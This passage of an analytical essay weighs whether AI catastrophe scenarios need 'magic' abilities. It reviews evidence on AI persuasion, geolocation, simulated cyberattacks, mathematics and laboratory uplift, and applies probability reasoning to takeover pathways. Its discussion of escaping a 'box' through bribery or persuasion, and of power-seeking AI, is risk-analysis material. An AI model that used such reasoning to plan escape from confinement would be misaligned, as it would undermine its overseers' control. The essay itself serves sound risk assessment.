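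The experiments are still very far from a nanofactory. The carbon placements were done at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the results come from the company that developed the method. Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the carbon paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. Errors also build up. If each step succeeds 93% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a hundred steps will all succeed about once in a thousand tries, and even a diamond cube ten nanometres wide contains about 176,000 atoms. Blue and colleagues report a first form of error correction, removing stray silicon atoms. Nothing in these experiments copies itself.

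No known physical law rules out dry, self-replicating nanomachines, but forty years passed between Drexler's proposal and the first carbon chains. Anyone who includes such machines in a scenario should therefore say who does the experiments and how long they take.

### Verdicts on eight claimed abilities

| Claimed ability | Verdict | Reason, and what remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Run a machine without any source of energy | Ruled out | Energy is conserved. A small trigger can still release energy that is already stored. |
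| React instantly across the solar system | Ruled out | No signal travels faster than light. Delays on Earth are a fraction of a second. |
| Predict for every program whether it will stop | Ruled out | Turing's proof. Many individual programs are still predictable, and a hacker needs only one flaw. |
| Solve every NP-complete problem quickly and exactly | Conjectured to be impossible | Nobody has a proof. Approximate answers are often good enough. |
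| Forecast the weather on a given day next year | Ruled out in practice | Chaos would demand absurdly precise measurements. Averages and short forecasts remain possible. |
| Establish general relativity from three webcam frames of an apple | Ruled out as stated | The frames can't separate Einstein's theory from Newton's. Telescope data or a physics textbook would remove the problem. |
| Work out how human bodies function by thought alone | Ruled out as stated | The answer depends on contingent facts. With published data and new experiments, this becomes a bottleneck. |
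| Build dry, self-replicating nanomachines | Not ruled out; severe bottlenecks | Researchers can place a few atoms reliably. Speed, error correction and self-copying all remain unsolved. |

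## Comparing the claimed abilities with what people and AI systems already do

One way to show that an ability is possible is to find someone or something that already has it. Mathematicians call this an existence proof. It can test the magic powers objection, because nobody can dismiss an ability as magic if a person or machine has already demonstrated it.

A demonstrated ability supports a claimed one only as far as the two are alike. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, but not that a machine can carry 300 people across the Atlantic. It also matters whether the feat happened as reported and what made it possible. If a prisoner escapes by bribing the guards, his escape is evidence of what money can do, but only weak evidence about intelligence. An ability that nobody has demonstrated may still be possible, as powered flight was in 1900.

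### Five people who seem to have magic powers

The pseudonymous blogger Expertium used this test in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (June 2025) against someone who had argued that a superintelligent AI couldn't do anything too weird. Expertium agrees that intelligence can't override the laws of physics, but argues that people call things magic long before that point, and lists five people whose feats already seem magical.

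Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players look at street-level photos and guess where they were taken. In an eight-minute video, he recognises Indonesia from a picture of blue sky and Jordan from a patch of pavement. A reader commenting on *Intelligence Is Not Magic* called the video heavily cherry-picked, and added that dozens of players are better and that Rainbolt himself credits deliberate practice. The selection seriously weakens the blue-sky example, because someone who guesses at thousands of skies will get a few right, and a highlights video can leave out the rest.

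But there is better evidence for the general skill. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 world championship finals. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round had an average score equal to that of a guess 70 km from the right spot. The players became this accurate through practice, but that doesn't matter much because a machine can practise too.

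The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot picture of New York after twenty minutes in a helicopter, and Expertium says he got the number of floors and windows right on every building. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, has played ten people while blindfolded. Readers replied that a camera can do the first and a chess program the second, and that neither would make its owner powerful. One reader thought blindfold chess was easier than it looks, because good players already picture the board when they think ahead. Both feats pass the test, but they only show that things machines have done for decades are possible.

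Expertium says that Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and takes this as a warning to anyone who would keep a superintelligence in a "box" where it can only exchange text with people. A reader quoted an account in which Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. The example is therefore evidence that confinement can fail when the prisoner has money and friends outside, but not evidence about intelligence. An AI system would have to acquire the money and friends first. Another reader offered a better case, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside.

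Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, speaking only by phone. But a reader pointed out that robbers surrounded by American police often have good reason to surrender, since the police won't let them trade hostages for an escape, and violence could get them killed or lengthen their sentences. Voss's success shows that words alone can get dangerous people to do what is already in their interest, whereas an AI system trying to talk its way out of confinement would usually need to persuade people to act against their interests.

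Rainbolt and Voss are the two examples worth keeping, and researchers have since measured how well AI systems can locate photos and persuade people.

### Locating photos

One of Expertium's readers predicted that a language model would reach Rainbolt's level within a few years, and that this would probably be the first "magical" ability. Another replied that AI systems trained for the game had been better than Rainbolt for years. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, which placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 km of the right spot, ranked in the top 0.01% of players and won all six of its games against one of the world's best professionals.

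General-purpose models don't quite match the better finalist yet. Mao and colleagues gave 23 of them the 42 championship rounds, with no internet access. A perfect guess scores 5,000 points, and the score falls with distance from the true location. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to a guess 207 km off, while the better finalist averaged 4,770. The model did better, scoring 4,646, when the researchers stopped it from moving along the street, mainly because moving uses up a limited number of steps.

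The comparison is uneven because the finalists had one minute a round and a map to click on, while the models could take up to 40 steps but had to give coordinates from memory. Ordinary players are easier to beat. In *GeoAgent* (2026), leading models did better than six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience, although the volunteers' average errors ranged widely, from 1,720 to 3,751 km.

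### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people and 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

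| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

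The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Outside the experiments, an AI system doesn't have to match human length and speed, so it keeps its advantage wherever people will read such long replies.

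In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

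These experiments refute the claim that nothing can persuade better than the best people, at least in text conversations between strangers. But the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. Shifting someone's view by 13 points on a policy question, or getting another 21 pence from them, is much easier than persuading a guard to break the rules.

### Attacking simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI systems can attack computer networks it has built for the purpose. In 2026, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability* quoted AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

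AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports how AI models performed on two simulated networks. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10.

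AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but AISI can't say precisely by how much, because the models succeed at nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them.

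At least one AI system can now carry out a long attack without human help. But the simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and AISI gave the models their initial access. AISI says the results don't show how the models would do against real, defended systems.

### Solving open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has produced some of the most striking demonstrations. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* even describes AI results such as the solution of the unit distance problem, a question about distances between points in the plane, as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. (Epoch AI is an organisation that tracks AI progress.)

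But mathematicians have to check such claims. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In fact, the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, hadn't known about. Company announcements are also a little like Rainbolt's video, because they tend to report successes without saying how many attempts failed.

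Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by fixing the list in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, picking ones he thought important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

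Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, and its total rose to five problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Writing in Lean makes the test harder, since people needed 1.2 million lines of code to translate one 18-page AI proof into Lean. Epoch AI concluded that breakthroughs of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon".

The count has risen quickly since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. Epoch AI doesn't count OpenAI's proofs towards any model's score, because they didn't come from attempts under the test's rules. The proofs are good evidence that AI can solve such problems, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds or what a success costs.

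### Novices in a biology laboratory

What an AI can do on a computer doesn't always carry over to the physical world. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. This raised the fear that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a capable virologist.

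Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

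Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to do so with AI and 12% without it.

There were some signs of a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the data in an analysis they planned only after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

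So few people finished the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. AI may therefore have helped, but the result is still strong evidence against the idea that access to these models made novices competent.

The participants' experience suggests why the models' test scores didn't carry over to laboratory work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The people who used AI most did no better at cell culture than the rest. A lack of laboratory skill held participants back, and written advice did little to make up for it.

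Other studies found larger effects, but mostly on computer-based tasks and written plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could carry out the work, which is harder than writing a plan. However, the models they used are now more than a year old, so their result doesn't show what a novice could do with today's models.

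### Combining the abilities

AI systems can now do several things that were claimed to be impossible. They can beat champion debaters at changing opinions, complete a 32-step attack and solve mathematical problems that experts consider important. Calling any of these abilities magic is out of date, but many catastrophe scenarios need one system to do several such things together.

One of Expertium's readers argued that a person with one extreme skill is nearly ordinary, whereas a system with all of them would be "a completely different game". Another asked whether any very clever person had ever acquired several seemingly magical skills. The five people on Expertium's list don't settle that question, since each is famous for one thing. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* points out that human intellectual abilities tend to go together. For example,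 scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. There are exceptions, including savants, who are brilliant at one thing and poor at most others.

A single AI system can have several of the claimed abilities to some degree, but none yet leads in all of them. GPT-5.5 came fifth of 23 in the championship photo rounds and completed the simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best persuader in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but came ninth in the photo rounds. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

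Having two abilities also doesn't guarantee being able to use them together. Mao and colleagues tested this by asking models to find, read or count objects that weren't visible from the starting point, so the models had to explore as well as recognise what they saw. No model got more than 35% right. Across the 23 models, skill at locating photos correlated only weakly (0.39) with skill at this task. In the four models whose failures the researchers examined, the most common problem was poor planning and navigation, not failure to recognise things. The simulated attacks are evidence on the other side, because a model had to keep to a plan through 32 steps, though all the steps involved the same kind of work.

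Scale also complicates the comparison. A reader of Expertium's post noted that companies and states already combine the skills of thousands of people without seeming magical. Another replied that an organisation can't copy its best employee, whereas an AI system could run a thousand copies of itself. Copying would let one persuader hold a thousand conversations at once, but it wouldn't necessarily give the system new abilities. If each conversation moves someone's opinion by 13 points and most of that change fades within a year, the effect on each of the thousand people is still small and mostly temporary.

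Even a large gain in one ability may raise the danger less than the size of the gain suggests. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that if a future trial found AI making novices five times as successful in the laboratory, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. This is only a forecast, and the same group had overestimated the results of the first trial.

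## Estimating the chance that at least one pathway works

AI systems already have some of the abilities that catastrophe scenarios require, but nobody knows whether any complete pathway would work. A forecaster can assign each pathway a probability, based on how confident they are that it would work, and then combine these into an overall chance that at least one does. The arithmetic is short, but the result depends heavily on whether the pathways tend to succeed and fail together.

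### A hundred unlikely pathways

It is easiest to start with the chance that every pathway fails. A pathway that works with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the pathways are independent, so that learning whether one works gives no information about the others. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of their separate chances of failure. In every other case at least one works, so:

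P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100 independent pathways each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 63%, so a long list of unlikely scenarios can look alarming.

Now suppose that all 100 pathways face the same single obstacle, such as running a biology laboratory without anyone noticing. If there is a 1% chance that an AI system could do this, each pathway still has a 1% chance of working, but either they all work or they all fail. The chance that at least one works is therefore only 1%, and adding another 100 pathways with the same obstacle wouldn't change it.

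The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is permissive, meaning that nature and our institutions leave many openings. Suppose also that each pathway has a 10% chance of working in a permissive world and no chance otherwise. Each pathway then has a 1% chance overall (10% of 10%), as before. In a permissive world, at least one of the hundred would almost certainly work, so the overall chance that at least one works is about 10%.

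However the pathways are related, the chance that at least one works is no lower than the chance of the most likely pathway and no higher than the sum of all the chances. The sum can be too high because it counts a case more than once if several pathways work in it. For 100 pathways at 1% each, the answer can be anything from 1% to 100%. It would be 100% if we knew that exactly one pathway would work but had no idea which.

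We can therefore learn little from the number of scenarios until we know how they depend on each other, even if we ignore pathways missing from the list. As the table shows, this dependence also determines how much refuting some of them lowers the chance that at least one works.

| How the 100 pathways are related | Chance that at least one works | Chance after ten turn out not to work |
|---|---|---|
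| Independent | 63% | 60% |
| All work or all fail together | 1% | 0% |
| 10% chance of a permissive world | 10% | 3.7% |
| Exactly one works | 100% | 100% |

Ten failures in a row lower the permissive-world figure because they would have only a 35% chance of happening in a permissive world but would be certain in any other. After fifty failures, the figure would be about 0.06%. If the pathways share their main obstacles, people who reply to the magic powers objection by conceding that most pathways are impossible weaken their own reply, because the concession lowers the chance that any of the others work.

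How much the failure of some pathways should make us doubt the rest depends on why they failed. A machine that needs no energy is impossible whatever else is true, so ruling it out is no evidence about whether an AI system could design a virus. But if ten quite different virus designs failed because nobody could get the virus to spread, we would have good reason to doubt the eleventh.

It therefore makes sense to estimate the shared conditions first. Newport doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence, and Ceglowski doubts that intelligence alone gives much power. Someone who thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being right should put the combined chance of all pathways that need a powerful superintelligence at no more than 25%, however many there are.

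Pathways can also be connected because, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out, a measure that helps against one scenario may amplify another. For example, restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies would keep them away from a doomsday cult, but could help a small group concentrate power. Blocking one pathway may therefore reduce the chance that at least one works by less than the blocked pathway's own probability.

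### What searching adds

These calculations leave out the attacker's ability to choose among plans. If 1% of candidate plans work, an attacker who tries one at random has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can first test 300 independent candidates has a 1 − 0.99^300 chance of finding at least one that works, which is about 95%. A high failure rate among plans therefore offers little protection if the attacker can easily find out which ones would fail.

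But even unlimited testing would succeed only 10% of the time in the permissive-world example, because no workable plan exists in the other 90% of cases. The 300 tests also have to be of different ideas, since 300 small variations on one bad idea are closer to a single test.

The time and money needed for each test depend on the field. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can copy it to a private computer and try millions of inputs, and each failure costs almost nothing. Tests in biology are slower because cells have to grow. If each test took eight weeks, as long as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 300 tests in a row would take about 46 years. A hundred laboratories working at once could finish in 24 weeks, but somebody would have to pay for them and keep their staff from asking questions. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check every answer, Epoch AI's repeated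 attempts at the Erdős problems were expensive.

Tests can also expose the attacker. Suppose that each test has a 1% chance of finding a workable plan and a 2% chance of alerting someone who stops the search. Even with unlimited tests, the attacker then has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a plan before being stopped.

Some plans can't be fully tested without carrying them out. An attacker can't be certain whether a virus will spread around the world without releasing it, or whether a country will recover from a blackout without causing one. They would have to rely on a substitute, such as a computer simulation, which will sometimes be wrong. Suppose every workable plan passes the simulation, but so do 5% of the unworkable ones. If 1% of plans work, then out of 10,000 candidates, 100 workable plans and 495 unworkable ones would pass, so only about one passing plan in six would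 succeed.

### Multiplying the steps of a single pathway

Each pathway also depends on several steps, so it is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If a plan needs six steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 26% chance (0.8^6). People who tell a vivid story about an AI takeover often overestimate its probability, the opposite of the critic's error, because each step sounds likely and they forget to multiply the probabilities.

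Multiplying is correct only if the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the 80% figures don't rest on that assumption, the chance that all six steps succeed could be as high as 80%, since one cause might make them succeed or fail together. It could also be zero, if the conditions that help one step prevent another. The 26% is also for only one plan, and with three independent plans like it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%.

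The best-known estimate of this sort is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would achieve, and are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. In the table below, "powerful AI" means these systems. All six premises concern the years up to 2070.

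| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
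| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He warned readers not to put much weight on the number. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total is sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to about 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%.

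He also called the estimate a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also felt that his whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that forecasts of that type are usually wrong. He noted, too, that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

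### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't make estimates in this way at all. His main example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning. Silver's figures implied only a 25% chance of passing the last two.

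Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecasting "a doomed methodology" and identifies three mistakes behind it. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a forecaster who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, and thirty give 4%.

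Silver's forecast is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Events given a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty, and *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. If we replace his combined 25% for the last two stages with the market's 75%, his forecast rises only from 1.6% to about 5%.

Yudkowsky's other example came from the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the probability of each step needed for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) to work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had gone well. He also saw only one realistic route to revival, and he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He accepted that imagining a string of successes is hard. His first version also included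 so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman defended the method more generally by noting that businesses routinely use it. To predict how many people will buy something, they estimate what share will complete each step of the purchase, and these forecasts do much better than a single guess. That is a fair defence of multiplication, but a business can count how many customers drop out at each step. Nobody can do that for an AI takeover, so the comparison doesn't show that the individual figures are accurate.

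Carlsmith knew of the criticism and tried to guard against it by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he had already grown used to the original numbers. He also pointed out that a forecast with very few steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many steps.

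Multiplying the probabilities is sound, but Yudkowsky has found mistakes that people make when they choose them. Readers can test the later figures by imagining that the early steps have already happened. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. He thinks things would look dire by then, but he still gives humanity a 60% chance of regaining control. People who expect a much higher risk could dispute that number even if they accept his method.

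### Does survival need many steps, or does ruin?

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that survival, rather than ruin, needs many things to go right, including technical solutions, sensible behaviour by the teams that build the systems, and coordination between countries. On this view, any one failure is enough for ruin, so the argument for ruin is disjunctive. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse. For example, if survival needed four independent things and each had an even chance, the probability of survival would be about 6%.

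Soares is open to the same criticism that Yudkowsky made of Silver, because he multiplies a list of stages and gets a small number. He accepts this, and says the stages are correlated because a civilisation competent enough to manage one would probably manage the others, so the chance of survival must be higher than the product. That chance also can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He remains pessimistic because he thinks governments handled COVID-19 badly and expects them to handle AI no better. His estimate therefore depends mainly on that judgement, and the number of hurdles matters much less than it first appears to.

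The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, uses a disjunctive argument for a narrower claim. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI system able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. This does not show that the system could defeat humans. One critic told Soares that an early rogue AI's victory is a separate premise that needs its own probability.

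*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* replies that a reluctance to use extreme probabilities, which lowers the estimate when people multiply the steps of an argument, can raise it when they combine alternatives. Suppose that fifty independent pathways each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 5%. If a cautious person finds it arrogant to assign any pathway less than 5%, and so assigns 5% to each, the combined chance comes to 92%.

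### Why a longer list seems more likely

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so an event seems more likely when its description lists more of the ways it could happen. In one experiment, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of American deaths. Others, who judged the parts separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

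Experts do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the chances of two named illnesses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half had three more illnesses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The second group also put gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

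The researchers also told 52 specialists about a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the chance of one possible outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying after leaving hospital but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

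The same effect can occur with catastrophe scenarios. Someone who has just read a detailed list of ways AI could kill people will probably give a higher estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe than someone who was asked without seeing the list, even if the list contains nothing new to them. A critic can lower the estimate by listing ways an attack could fail.

The shorter description doesn't necessarily give the better answer. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that a list may remind doctors of illnesses they had overlooked, in which case the higher figure may be an improvement. But with the heart attack patient there was nothing to be reminded of, and every group's estimate was higher than the published frequency. The researchers advise doctors to describe all the possibilities in similar detail. For AI, this would mean listing the ways a plan could fail, or people could stop it, as carefully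 as the ways it could succeed.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A critic may answer all of this with a general argument that no pathway can work. The probability of catastrophe then seems to be zero, or so small that it doesn't matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it is usually higher. An argument for safety gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument is sound, and it might not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

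P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so they assume only a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

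A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. An argument with thirty steps, each with a 0.01% chance of containing an error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

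An argument can be flawed in its calculation, its model of the particular situation, or its underlying theory. Errors in the theory are the hardest to notice. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. A critic who says that known physics excludes an ability takes a similar risk, though the risk is small where the physics is as well tested as the conservation of energy.

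The formula also applies to the magic powers objection. Suppose a critic argues that no pathway can lead to catastrophe, and we think the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed. If we also think there is a 10% chance of a workable pathway when the argument is flawed, the overall chance that some pathway works is 0.5%. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses would lower that chance. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the chance of a workable pathway falls to 0.025%. Ord and colleagues recommend this approach and discuss how physicists used it in the safety case for a particle collider.

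The hard part is estimating the probability of catastrophe if the critic's argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An error in a textbook's derivation of the conservation of energy wouldn't make perpetual motion machines plausible, because so much other evidence supports the law. A critic can reasonably use a tiny probability here if the conclusion has that kind of support, but not if the argument is the only reason to believe it.

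Mistakes can also make a danger look too great. Suppose an argument puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99%, but we think there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case we would put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The formula then gives 81%. Allowing for error moves any extreme estimate towards the middle, whether it is high or low.

### How small a remainder can people ignore?

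Even when a good argument can't bring the probability of a danger to zero, that danger should affect a decision only if there is some reason to think that one choice makes it more likely than the other. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid someone to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two dangers cancel out.

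The philosophical version of the worry is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky (2007) introduced in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "my magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people (quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*). In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. A few symbols can make the threat vastly larger but hardly less believable, so someone who always multiplies the size of a harm by its probability would have to pay.

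*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. If Pascal gave this promise even one chance in a quadrillion of being kept, his expected gain would be 1,000 happy days. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and claims no magic, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

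Critics of AI catastrophe sometimes compare the argument for it to Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger demands Pascal's wallet by making a huge threat with a tiny probability of coming true. Most people think Pascal should refuse, though philosophers disagree about why. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the comparison doesn't fit, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of the estimates by Carlsmith and Soares. A critic who thinks both men are badly wrong won't be persuaded, but that critic is disputing their evidence, and the comparison to Pascal's mugging doesn't help settle that dispute.

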